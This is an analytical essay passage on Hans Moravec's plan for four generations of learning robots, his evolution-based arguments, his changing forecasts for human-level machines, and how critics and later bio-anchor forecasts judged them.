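This kind of learning is slow. A recipe with ten steps and three alternatives at each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible versions. The robot can avoid trying them all by adjusting the weights step by step, but only if it penalises the step that caused the problem. Moravec's rule penalises whatever the robot did recently, so a knock to the elbow may also count against the way it was holding the pan. The robot needs many repetitions, each a physical collision in the kitchen, to separate causes from coincidences. Moravec expected teaching robots new tasks to be very tedious, whether by programming or by reward and punishment.

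### Third generation: rehearsing in a world model

The third generation has a world model, a simulation of the robot's surroundings and its own actions. Before cooking, the robot runs through the task many times in simulation. Whenever the simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the software changes the weights just as it would after a real collision. The robot thus learns to use its other hand before it cooks the real dinner. Afterwards it can replay what it did and try variations. It might also invent some of its own programs, if a simpler program can measure how close a sequence of actions comes to the goal and supply the "good" and "bad" signals.

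Practising in simulation removes most of the drawbacks of learning from mistakes, but someone has to build the simulation. Earlier robots could already map the space around them, but a world model also has to include things the robot cannot see, such as the likely contents of a kitchen counter or the force needed to turn a tap. By 1999, Moravec had divided this knowledge into three kinds: physical facts such as weight and texture, cultural facts such as an object's value and proper place, and psychological facts about the beliefs and preferences of people and other robots. Building the model would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience. The model would also have to correct itself against real events, since a robot that practises in an inaccurate simulation learns the wrong lessons.

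Moravec thought a world model would give robots "a kind of consciousness". If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could consult its simulation and answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. The idea dates back at least to *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), where he saw the beginnings of self-awareness in his own laboratory's machines, whose route planners already compared possible moves within an internal map. He suggested that, with a verbal interface, such a robot could explain that it had turned right because it didn't think it could fit through the opening on the left.

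In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT rejected internal world models and instead connected sensors to motors through networks of simple behaviours, such as avoiding an obstacle or heading for a goal. In his encyclopaedia article *Robotics*, Moravec (2003) accepted that many insects seem to work this way, but he considered the approach too erratic for large or dangerous machines. It also offered no direct way to specify a long, complex sequence of actions, such as the steps for making Stroganoff.

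### Fourth generation: joining reasoning to the model

A third-generation robot can think about a particular dinner in a particular kitchen, but it cannot generalise. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program, descended from theorem provers and from expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Such programs already reasoned well in narrow fields, but their symbols meant nothing without a person to interpret them. In 1991 Moravec complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

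A medical program needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argued that a robot's simulator could do both jobs for its reasoning program. The simulator would turn camera images into statements the program can use, for example that a knife is on the countertop, and turn the program's conclusions into actions. He cited a geometry theorem prover that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM in 1959. It checked each statement against a diagram before trying to prove it, so it didn't waste effort on false ones. A robot could test its ideas against its simulation in the same way.

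Moravec did not extend the Stroganoff example to this generation. Presumably the robot could work out that its elbow would hit any cabinet below a certain height, and in an unfamiliar kitchen it could ask for a different worktop before starting.

### Why reasoning comes last

In 1991 Moravec thought the conventional AI industry would keep improving reasoning programs during the decades in which robots learned to see and imagine, and that by the 2030s these programs should be "quite superhuman". Reasoning would still come last in robots because they could not use the programs earlier. The programs needed small amounts of clear, correct information, whereas cameras produce huge amounts of noisy data. Robots would need a world model to organise that data, and good perception to build the model.

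He also thought that perception and movement were by far the larger part of the problem. In *Robots That Rove* he estimated that animals had been developing their senses and muscle control for a billion years and common sense for about a million. He called deep thinking a cultural invention a few thousand years old and "little more than a parlor trick". By 1991 two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level, but the only machine roboticists could build to find and move the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

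The chess example is better evidence than the evolutionary dates that abstract thought is easier than seeing. An ability might have appeared late because it was of little use to earlier animals, even if it was easy, or because it was so hard that it took half a billion years to evolve. The dates fit both explanations. The performance of machines does suggest that chess and theorem proving are easier than seeing, though it is weaker evidence that all abstract thought is equally easy.

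Moravec's third reason for starting with moving robots was that intelligence seems to follow from mobility. Plants stay in one place and show no sign of intelligence. Among molluscs, clams hardly move and have simple nervous systems, while octopuses and squid roam widely and have large brains. He saw a similar pattern in robotics. An assembly-line arm works in nearly identical conditions every time, so a cheap specialised method works best, while a roving robot keeps encountering surprises and needs more general methods.

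Moravec imagined sending Uranus, one of his laboratory's robots, to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a corridor. The robot fails to recognise a door covered in posters, loses count and heads for a stairwell. A separate program that constantly checks for drops then takes control and backs it away. An onlooker might say that the robot got scared and forgot its errand. Moravec thought this was a fair description, because an octopus hunting for food can be distracted by danger in the same way, and its nervous system evolved independently of ours. He concluded that the demands of moving around push animals and robots towards similar designs.

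### Ten million times faster than evolution

For this route to be practical, robots must make in decades the progress that took animals hundreds of millions of years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec supported this by comparing the number of neurons in animals with the bits of memory in large computers. The table gives his approximate figures.

| Animals | Neurons | First appeared | Computers with similar numbers of bits |
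|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 million years ago | 1955 |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| Small mammals | Up to several hundred million | 220 million years ago | 1985 |
| Early primates | Up to several billion | Soon after 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million years ago | 2000 |

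Computers gained about as much in a decade as nervous systems did in 100 million years, so they developed about ten million times faster. The ratio is fairly steady, ranging from about 7 million to 16 million between successive rows. Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. A different match would move all the computer dates earlier or later without changing the rate.

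The choice of animals is a bigger problem. Moravec said he was comparing the biggest nervous systems of each period, but he used small mammals for a period when, by his own account, dinosaurs had brains with several billion neurons. The table shows steady growth only because he followed our own ancestors and left out animals with larger brains. The table also measures the memory of large computers, which is not the same as the ability of robots.

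*Robots, After All* compares the pace of robot development with that of animal evolution. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry would take robots 35 years. This assumes that evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty, as Moravec openly stated. He did not apply the assumption consistently. The same rate would put the mouse, monkey and human generations about 15, 7 and 5 years after their respective predecessors, but he spaced them a decade apart to match the growth of computing power.

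In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec also estimated that evolution's trial and error had taken at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, and said that engineers had already covered much of the same ground. He took this as a sign that AI needs only a feasible amount of engineering trial and error.

Moravec did not explain how he got 10^18. It works out to about two billion animals a year over 550 million years. That could be right for our direct ancestors and their close relatives, but it is far too low for animals in general, since *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites an estimate of 10^19 insects alive today. Even 10^18 attempts are far too many for physical robots. A million robots each making one attempt a second would need about 32,000 years. Moravec's estimate is reassuring only if engineers can manage with far fewer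 attempts than evolution, or make most of them in simulation.

Shulman and Bostrom calculate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution by brute force. To simulate the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 floating-point operations per second. Even the lowest figure is nearly seven billion times the 16-bit speed of the Colossus 2 data centre. Engineers could avoid much of this work, because natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the reduction, which could be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The calculation means that Moravec's timetable depends on how much more efficiently engineers search than natural selection does, but it does not refute him, because he never proposed blind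 evolution on this scale.

### Products to pay for the climb

Moravec believed that steady engineering could produce intelligent robots without great theories, although he allowed that theories would help. In his plan, each new robot had to benefit a customer, just as each small change in evolution has to benefit the animal that has it. The income from each robot would pay for the next.

Moravec told Hanson that this would work better for robots than for ordinary computers. People who use computers can do the hard parts themselves, such as getting information from the physical world and acting on the results. A robot has to do these things to be useful, so any improvement in perception or movement makes it easier to sell. He hoped the robot industry would eventually become much bigger than the information industry of the 1990s.

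The table shows the products Moravec planned. The earlier dates come from the business plan he described in the preface to *Robot*, and the later ones from the slides for his talk *Robots*.

| Product | What it does | Date in the preface | Date in the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation head | Steers existing industrial vehicles | About 2000 | 2005 |
| Home vacuum cleaner | Maps a home and cleans it unattended | 2005 | 2010 |
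| Utility robot | Uses arms and runs programs for several tasks | Not given | 2015 |
| Universal robot | Runs programs for most simple chores | 2010 | 2020 |

The navigation head was to be a basketball-sized device with several cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer. Factories could fit it to vehicles they already used, so Moravec did not need to design a new vehicle for each job. He counted 10,000 automatic guided vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and perhaps a million forklift trucks as candidates. A worker would teach the vehicle a delivery route by leading it through once.

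These industrial machines would cost around $10,000 each, and the income and experience from them would support a consumer product costing about $1,000. In *Universal Robots*, Moravec (1998) called his design for a home vacuum cleaner "Dustbot". About once a second, it would measure the distance to several thousand nearby points and add them to a three-dimensional map. It might ask its owner when and how often to clean each room. Later models would gain arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, then grow into larger utility robots that could fetch objects, open doors and mow lawns. Manufacturers would have a reason to improve the robots wherever customers found them too weak, clumsy or slow.

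### Six months without a serious fault

Moravec based his requirements on the failure of earlier companies. In the 1980s several small American firms sold robots for transport, cleaning and security that often cost more than $50,000 and needed experts to install them. None sold more than a few dozen per decade. He concluded that robots had to be reasonably priced and work for at least six months without a serious fault, and that customers had to be able to set them up without specialists.

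The six-month figure came from his experience with customers, who routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves into corners, got lost, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs. They forgave such failures in a robot that had already worked for six months, much as they would forgive an employee for taking a sick day.

Engineers could reach this standard by fixing the most frequent fault, running the robot until a rarer one appeared, then fixing that too. Suppose a robot has three faults, which occur on average once a month, once every three months and once a year. Together they cause a failure about every three weeks. Fixing the most frequent fault raises the average time between failures to 2.4 months, and fixing the next raises it to a year. The rarest fault takes the longest to find, but twelve robots can reveal it in a month, while one would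 take a year. Selling more robots would therefore improve their reliability as well as bring in money.

Moravec knew of robots that had worked faultlessly for years after this process, but only on prearranged routes, where there are few surprises. The best robots that made their own maps in the mid-1990s could navigate office corridors for days before getting confused. Most of them used flat maps, in which different places can look alike and small obstacles or overhanging objects may not appear. He expected three-dimensional maps to extend reliable navigation from days to months. New kinds of surprise can still keep arising in a home or office, so nobody could know in advance how many rounds of repair would be enough.

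Another weakness of the product sequence is that customers satisfied with a cheap, simple machine may not pay for a more intelligent one. Moravec's 2003 article describes the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded. It cleans a room reasonably well by spiralling, following edges and backing away from drops, without needing a three-dimensional map like Dustbot's. Moravec had noted in 2000 that new organisms and products are as likely to be simpler as more complex, but he expected complexity to keep rising because the simple designs face the most competition.

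### Whether engineers have to follow evolution

McCarthy objected to this style of argument in his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He read Moravec as recommending neural networks because animals have them, but acknowledged that he might have misunderstood. He called the inference fallacious because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

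The same objection applies to the order of the four generations. Perception may have come before reasoning in animals because animals, unlike AI programs, have to survive at every stage of their evolution. Evolution cannot produce a brain that reasons about abstract problems but has no body to keep it alive, whereas engineers can build a reasoning program without a body. Companies can sell such a program if people supply the information it needs, as the makers of language models later did.

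In 1998, Moravec countered Duch by arguing that evolution shows there is a path of small, individually useful steps, and that if natural trial and error could find them, human engineers could too. Engineers also had an advantage, he wrote, because "we can cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". In 1991 he had compared this to looking up solutions at the back of a textbook.

This is a good reason to think that engineers can follow evolution's path, but it does not show that they have to, and Moravec did not really claim that. He gave his robots wheels because legs use too much power, and he thought fast serial processors allowed better control systems than the brain's slow components. In *Robots That Rove* he called building from the bottom up "the surest bet". He accepted that researchers who started with reasoning might also succeed, and thought the two approaches would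 most likely meet in the middle.

Copying biology is also easier for the earlier generations. The partial wiring diagrams that Moravec listed in 1984 covered a sea slug, the flight controller of a locust and the early stages of vertebrate vision. They might help an engineer working on perception or movement, but they offer little help with a robot's beliefs about its owner or with abstract reasoning, which belong to the third and fourth generations.

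Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Our existence therefore shows that human intelligence is possible, but it may reveal very little about how hard it is to reach.

Clever animals outside our own lineage are better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than we are, because we could have existed without them. Octopuses and crows suggest that evolution can produce fairly advanced learning and problem solving by more than one route, which supports Moravec's forecast for the lower robot generations. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should raise our confidence in human-level AI, although on some assumptions it is also consistent with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve.

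The case for the human generation depends partly on how intelligent other animals are. Moravec wrote in 1984 that some dolphins are as good as people at many kinds of problem solving. If so, evolution has come close to human intelligence at least twice. McCarthy thought that modern humans were probably the most intelligent animals individually. If they are far ahead of the rest, evolution has taken the last step to human intelligence only once.

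## The dates Moravec gave for human-level machines

In the mid-1970s Moravec thought a computer as powerful as the human brain could exist in about ten years if it were built with a budget like that of the Moon landings. In 1999 he expected commercial robots as capable as people by 2040. The first date was for hardware alone, so the gap of more than fifty years between the dates is not a delay in a single forecast. The table, which separates the two kinds of date, draws on his texts from each period and on the short history of his forecasts that he wrote in 2004.

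| Written | Date | What would exist | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1976 | Mid-1980s | Hardware | A crash programme costing a few billion dollars |
| 1978 | About 1988 | Hardware | "Great cost" |
| 1978 | About 2000 | Hardware | $10 million, or a year's salary with specialised circuits |
| 1978 | 2010 | Working machines | Technology keeps its pace relative to evolution |
| Late 1970s | Late 1990s | Hardware | A supercomputer, with the effort spent on weapons laboratories |
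| 1988 | Before 2010 | Hardware | A $10 million supercomputer |
| 1988 | About 2028 | Hardware, described as humanlike performance | A $10,000 personal computer |
| 1988 | By 2030 | Hardware | A $1,000 personal computer |
| 1988 | About 2038 | Working robots | None given |
| 1998 | 2020s | Hardware | A computer costing about $1,000 |
| 1999 | 2040 | Working robots | Four generations, a decade each |
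| 2000 | About 2050 | Working machines able to do any human task | First universal robots in 2020 |

### From a crash programme to a personal computer

Moravec's ten-year plan was to link a million of the new microprocessors. He intended researchers to develop the programs on the machine as it grew, so the ten years covered only the hardware. He was less careful about this distinction at the time, promising in the introduction to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* a way of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

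In the same essay, Moravec estimated that a million small computers with enough memory would cost $1 billion, at about $1,000 each if bought in quantity. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into cars and washing machines, and another tenfold in the next five, bringing the whole machine down to $1 million. This requires price-performance to double every year, a pace he later reported for the 1990s but not for the 1970s or 1980s. He later gave a doubling time of two years for the period before 1980, and at that rate the same fall in price would take 20 years.

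In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec assumed that computer prices would fall more slowly, tenfold every five years. He estimated that 10,000 of the largest scientific computers, at $10 million each, would match a person with the right program. They would cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". Twenty years of falling prices would cut the cost by a factor of 10,000, to $10 million, by the end of the century.

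This essay also gives a date for working machines that doesn't rely on an estimate of computing power. Moravec reckoned that about 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. He set the matching steps in technology 30 years apart, with electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines by 1980". The next step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010". The comparison depends heavily on which milestones he chose, and the 1980 milestone was still two years away when he wrote.

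By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that no government would pay for an AI version of Apollo. He changed his estimate to about twenty years, assuming people would put as much effort into AI as into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that much effort seemed unlikely, so he stopped proposing budgets and extrapolated computer prices instead. His figure for the brain was then ten trillion operations per second. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. A ten-thousandfold fall in price over 20 years means that price-performance doubles every 18 months.

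The supercomputer forecast came true years early. In his 2004 account, Moravec described a machine at Virginia Tech that linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, cost about $6 million and exceeded ten trillion operations per second. He added that such machines were not available for robotics work.

### The gap between the hardware and the robots

Each time Moravec gave dates for both cheap hardware and human-level machines, he put the machines about ten years later. In 1978 he gave 2000 for the hardware and 2010 for the machines. In 1988 he gave 2030 and about 2038, and at the end of the 1990s he gave "before 2030" and 2040. He never stated a ten-year rule, and he based the 2010 date on evolution, so the first gap may be a coincidence.

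The later gap is harder to explain, because Moravec wrote in his 1998 preface that the four generations are evenly spaced as a result of matching animal brains to "steadily rising computer power". If the schedule follows the hardware, the human generation should arrive as soon as its hardware is available. His schedule allows about 25 months for each of the 14.3 doublings from the lizard's computer to the human one. The next table starts from his lizard robot in 2010 and applies each of the three doubling times he reported for the past.

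| Generation | Doublings after the lizard | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years | Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 4.3 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 | About 2020 |
| Monkey | 10.0 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | About 2030 |
| Human | 14.3 | 2024 | 2031 | 2039 | 2040 |

The two-year column almost reproduces his schedule, although he thought computers had been improving faster than that since 1980. At the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, robots would have human-scale hardware 16 years before his date for human-level robots. His schedule also left extra time at the start. Personal computers ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998 and needed only 3.3 more doublings to reach the lizard's 5,000, which would take until 2001 with yearly doubling and 2005 with doubling every two years.

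Moravec rounded his hardware dates loosely, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 1999 article allowed 30 or 40 years for personal computers to catch up with the brain. A year later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he used the same three doubling times but wrote "two or three decades". On the longer estimate, the hardware arrives between 2029 and 2039, which may leave hardly any gap.

The extra years would most obviously go to programming. Moravec expected the monkey generation's world model to need thousands of programmers, who could not test it properly on a robot too slow to run it. His business plan also required sales of each generation to fund the next, and those sales might grow more slowly than chips improve.

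Moravec's own work already showed some sign of this. In his 2000 talk, robots that built three-dimensional maps used a billion calculations per second. In 2004 his company Seegrid was building vehicles with about the same computing power, although yearly doubling would have given them 16 times as much. A company that wants a reliable, reasonably priced vehicle has little reason to add computing power its programs cannot use, so robots can fall behind personal computers for years at a time.

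Caution was probably a factor too. Moravec's ten-year and twenty-year dates had failed, and by 1998 he described his call for billions of dollars of hardware as implausible. He also admitted that *Mind Children* had been wrong about household robots.

Moravec allowed even more time in his 2000 talk. He wrote that the computing power of robot controllers doubles "every year or two" and that robots should catch up with people within half a century. Getting from a billion calculations per second to his figure for the brain takes 16.6 doublings, or 17 to 33 years at that rate. His slides put the first universal robots in 2020, ten years later than in the preface, and robots comparable to larger mammals in 2030. They give no dates for the monkey and human generations, but if each took another decade, they would arrive in 2040 and 2050. These dates fit his statement in the abstract that automation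 should be able to handle every human task "by mid-century".

### Finney's complaint in 1999

In a November 1999 mailing-list message titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney (1999) pointed out that Moravec's date had moved later. *Mind Children* had predicted that the computing power for human-level AI would be available in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030, but by 1999 Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040. Finney concluded that in about ten years Moravec had "pushed out the achievement of AI by ten to thirty years".

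Finney was comparing a date for hardware with a date for working machines. The date for a $1,000 computer did not slip between the two books, even though Moravec raised the computing requirement tenfold. For working robots, Moravec looked ahead half a century in the 1988 text, to about 2038, so that date slipped by only two years.

Moravec's own summary makes his record look worse. In the 1998 preface he wrote that both books put humanlike performance forty years away, first in $10,000 computers and then in $1,000 ones. By that account, his predicted date slipped ten years in the ten years between the books. It slipped faster over the longer period from 1978 to 1999, when his date for working machines moved from 2010 to 2040, or 30 years in 21. Most of that slip came before *Mind Children*, when he gave up on large budgets and began to extrapolate more carefully.

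### Whether Moravec predicted strong AI by 2010

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) used Moravec as the first example in a critique of forecasts based on the brain. The critique is an imaginary dialogue in which a character called Moravec presents his new book, *Mind Children*, in 1988. The character predicts strong AI, meaning AI with general human intelligence, in "2010 or thereabouts", when he expects supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second.

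Several readers objected to the attribution in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Paul Christiano called it uncharitable and thought it probably rested on a misreading. The only source he could find was the sentence about a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. He took Moravec to be predicting large effects from AI between those dates, with wide margins of error.

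The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went back to the book and found that Moravec had predicted, under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power within that time. Kokotajlo also found a passage in which Moravec described a robot that would work alongside people "in half a century". It would reason far better than a person, but its perception and movement would probably be only about as good as ours.

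Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, pointed to Moravec's 1998 paper, which forecast that cheap human-scale computing would arrive in the 2020s, with only the steepest of several curves reaching it as early as 2020 or 2021. Branwen took this hardware to be something serious research needed before it could start. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely.

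The 1988 text supports the critics. It gives 2010 as the date for a computer, and it describes a working robot in about 2038 that only equals people at seeing and moving. Moravec would hardly have written that about a world that had already had strong AI for 28 years. According to a description of his book held by the Social Science Research Council, he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, which is about 2028. Yudkowsky was right that Moravec once predicted intelligent machines by 2010, but that prediction is in the 1978 essay and came from the analogy with evolution, not from the calculation that Yudkowsky criticised.

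### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky's main objection applies to any date Moravec might have given. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two factors.

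Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues, as the real one might well have, that if his estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date changes by only about ten years. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the brain's computing power is the right quantity to estimate. If AI uses computation in a very different way from a brain, the number of operations in a brain can't be used to estimate how many an AI needs.

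Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should also use 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. We reject that inference because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thought we would reject the comparison of computing power just as quickly if we knew how each kind of mind used its computation.

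He gave one reason to expect a large difference. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises in a fraction of a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing huge numbers of operations at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. So he was confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could match the brain with fewer operations. He imagined a textbook from the future that explained how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which would have had about a millionth of the power in Moravec's estimate.

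The energy comparison shows that a resource used by both brains and computers is not enough to predict a date, but computation is a better guide to ability than energy. A program does the same number of operations on an old chip as on a new one, though it may use a thousandth of the energy on the new one. If a chip is too slow, the program cannot finish in time to catch a falling cup, however much electricity is available. Moravec also compared particular tasks for which programs already existed, such as finding edges in an image. His argument is weakest where he extends the comparison to abilities that nobody had programmed.

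Chess supports Yudkowsky's point that the requirement falls as knowledge grows, since a modern program needs a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power to match Kasparov. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI needs 2^*g* times the computing power available today. If available power doubles every *a* years and better programs halve the requirement every *b* years, the two meet after

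*T* = *g* / (1/*a* + 1/*b*) years

With a millionfold gap (*g* = 20) and power doubling every two years, the wait is 40 years if programs never improve and 20 years if they halve the requirement every two years. But *g* depends on what programmers know today. If they would need a million times the brain's computing power to make up for their ignorance, *g* is 40, and the wait is 40 years even if programs improve at that rate. Moravec's calculation keeps the requirement fixed at the brain's computing power, so its date can be too late because programs improve, or too early because programmers would need more power than the brain has.

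Yudkowsky also had the imaginary Moravec argue that evolution is a poor designer, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should not find that power hard to arrange. Yudkowsky answered that the supercomputers of 1988 should then already match the vision and agility of spiders. This is a fair use of Moravec's own scale, because he rated the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, at a billion computations per second, ten times his later figure for a housefly. It is still a weak test, because nobody was using a Cray to control a robot spider.

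Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about the difficulty of evolving intelligence, defended Moravec's general approach in the comments. He wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human work on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should use both but give computing power the most attention, because it had changed the most. He thought Moravec's methods looked fairly good for such a hard problem, although by 2021 AI was years behind the forecast and prices had fallen more slowly than expected.

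Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, replied that a constant amount of research still produces a growing stock of algorithms. She doubted that any reasonable amount of extra computing would let the chess methods of the 1990s match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new methods mostly allow the improvement to continue. If so, computing power can look like the main cause of progress even though none of it would have happened without the new methods.

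Yudkowsky acknowledged that in 1999 he had estimated that AI would transcend human intelligence by 2020, and had wanted people to try for 2005. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that people always forecast strong AI thirty years ahead. Moravec's 1978 forecast was close to this, at 32 years ahead, but his later ones were 40 or 50 years ahead.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

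Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most elaborate successor to Moravec's method in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her estimates as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The term covers AI with very large effects on the world, with or without a body, so her dates are not directly comparable with Moravec's date for a robot.

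Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a brain, while Cotra estimated the total computation needed to train AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. Since it is unclear what counts as "training" a brain, she used six interpretations, which she called biological anchors. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, using trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Moravec's calculation did not include growth in budgets or a decline in the computation required.

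Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing speed shows why training matters. At 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in 30 years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about the same number of floating-point operations, but GPT-3 was far from human level. With the methods of the time, 30 years' worth of a brain's computation was not enough to train a machine to human level.

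Yudkowsky made the same objection to Cotra as to Moravec, and also disputed her assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. If that had been true in the past, he argued, researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with methods from before 2017 and only about twice the computation, and AlphaGo with methods from 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation. He thought both claims absurd, because some later methods could do things that earlier ones could not do at any realistic scale.

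In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 in 2022. Alexander drew on John Crox's comparison of the forecast's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had been close on spending and chip prices. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and efficiency had instead tripled each year. Cotra had based her figure for algorithms mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, and had written that she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

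Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander describes human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude away. Growth of that size takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the faster one, so a forecast that starts in 2020 moves from about 2042 to about 2032. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's full model and got 2030 instead of 2043.

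This correction is itself uncertain, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the yearly gain from algorithms at between twofold and sixfold. With the same growth in computation, the simple calculation gives about 2034 for a twofold gain and 2029 for a sixfold one. These dates are much closer to each other than either is to 2052.

Alexander concluded that Cotra's structure was sound and that one bad estimate had ruined the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this. One of Cotra's anchors counts all the computation done by animals during evolution, over 90% of it by tiny worms called nematodes. The paper takes this as a sign that the method for choosing anchors was no longer relevant to the question, in which case averaging them cannot help. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes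 if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, which is based on the human brain.

The reply also explains when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five, but a single hopeless guess makes the result unreliable. Moravec's brain estimate multiplies quantities he could measure or bound, and his date for cheap hardware held up well. His date for a working robot also depends on how long it takes to find the programs, for which he had no measurement.

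Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but events have not clearly supported his reasons. He expected researchers to find a new approach before Cotra's method paid off, and he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop bringing improvements at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Alexander finds that scaling mostly continued to work and that no such change of approach has occurred. According to the reply, test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation before it answers, is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The reply cites GPT-5, which improved on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training computation, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before.

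## How robots and reasoning programs developed in practice

Moravec expected that by 2010, robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Nobody was selling such a robot that year. In late 2026, a few companies are testing similar robots, while AI systems without bodies have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

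### The first generation: vacuum cleaners and warehouse tuggers

The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner cost about $200 in 2003, according to *Robots, After All*. In the 2008 reissue of his 1999 article, Moravec called it a "simple beast" that moves randomly, senses only the obstacles next to it and can get trapped in clutter. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home became common later, but they still only clean floors.

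The other robot was a tugger, a vehicle that pulls loads through warehouses and factories, made by Moravec's own company, Seegrid, which had sold its first dozen by late 2007. A worker leads the tugger along a route once. About once a second, its four wide-angle cameras capture the surroundings, and the software picks out a few thousand distinctive patches and estimates their positions in three dimensions. It combines these into maps of a 30-metre "tunnel" around the route, then compares the surroundings on later trips with the maps. Because it weighs thousands of uncertain measurements together, it can tolerate poor visibility, changes in lighting and objects that have moved.

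The tugger tests the claim that ability follows computing power. Its computer ran at about 5,000 MIPS, the speed the 1999 article required for a lizard, so the hardware was in a commercial robot about three years early. But the tugger could only follow routes, and Seegrid still planned to add the ability to find, pick up and drop loads. In 2008 Moravec kept the date of 2010 but raised the lizard's requirement to 20,000 MIPS. Desktop computers already exceeded 10,000 MIPS, so the new figure was less than twice their speed. A lack of computing power therefore does not explain why the general helper failed to appear. Engineers did not yet have programs that could reliably find and handle ordinary household objects.

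Robots made faster progress at driving. In October 2005 several cars crossed a 132-mile desert course without a driver, and in 2007 several drove themselves for half a day in urban traffic conditions. The cars were impressive, but each did a single job, so they were not universal robots.

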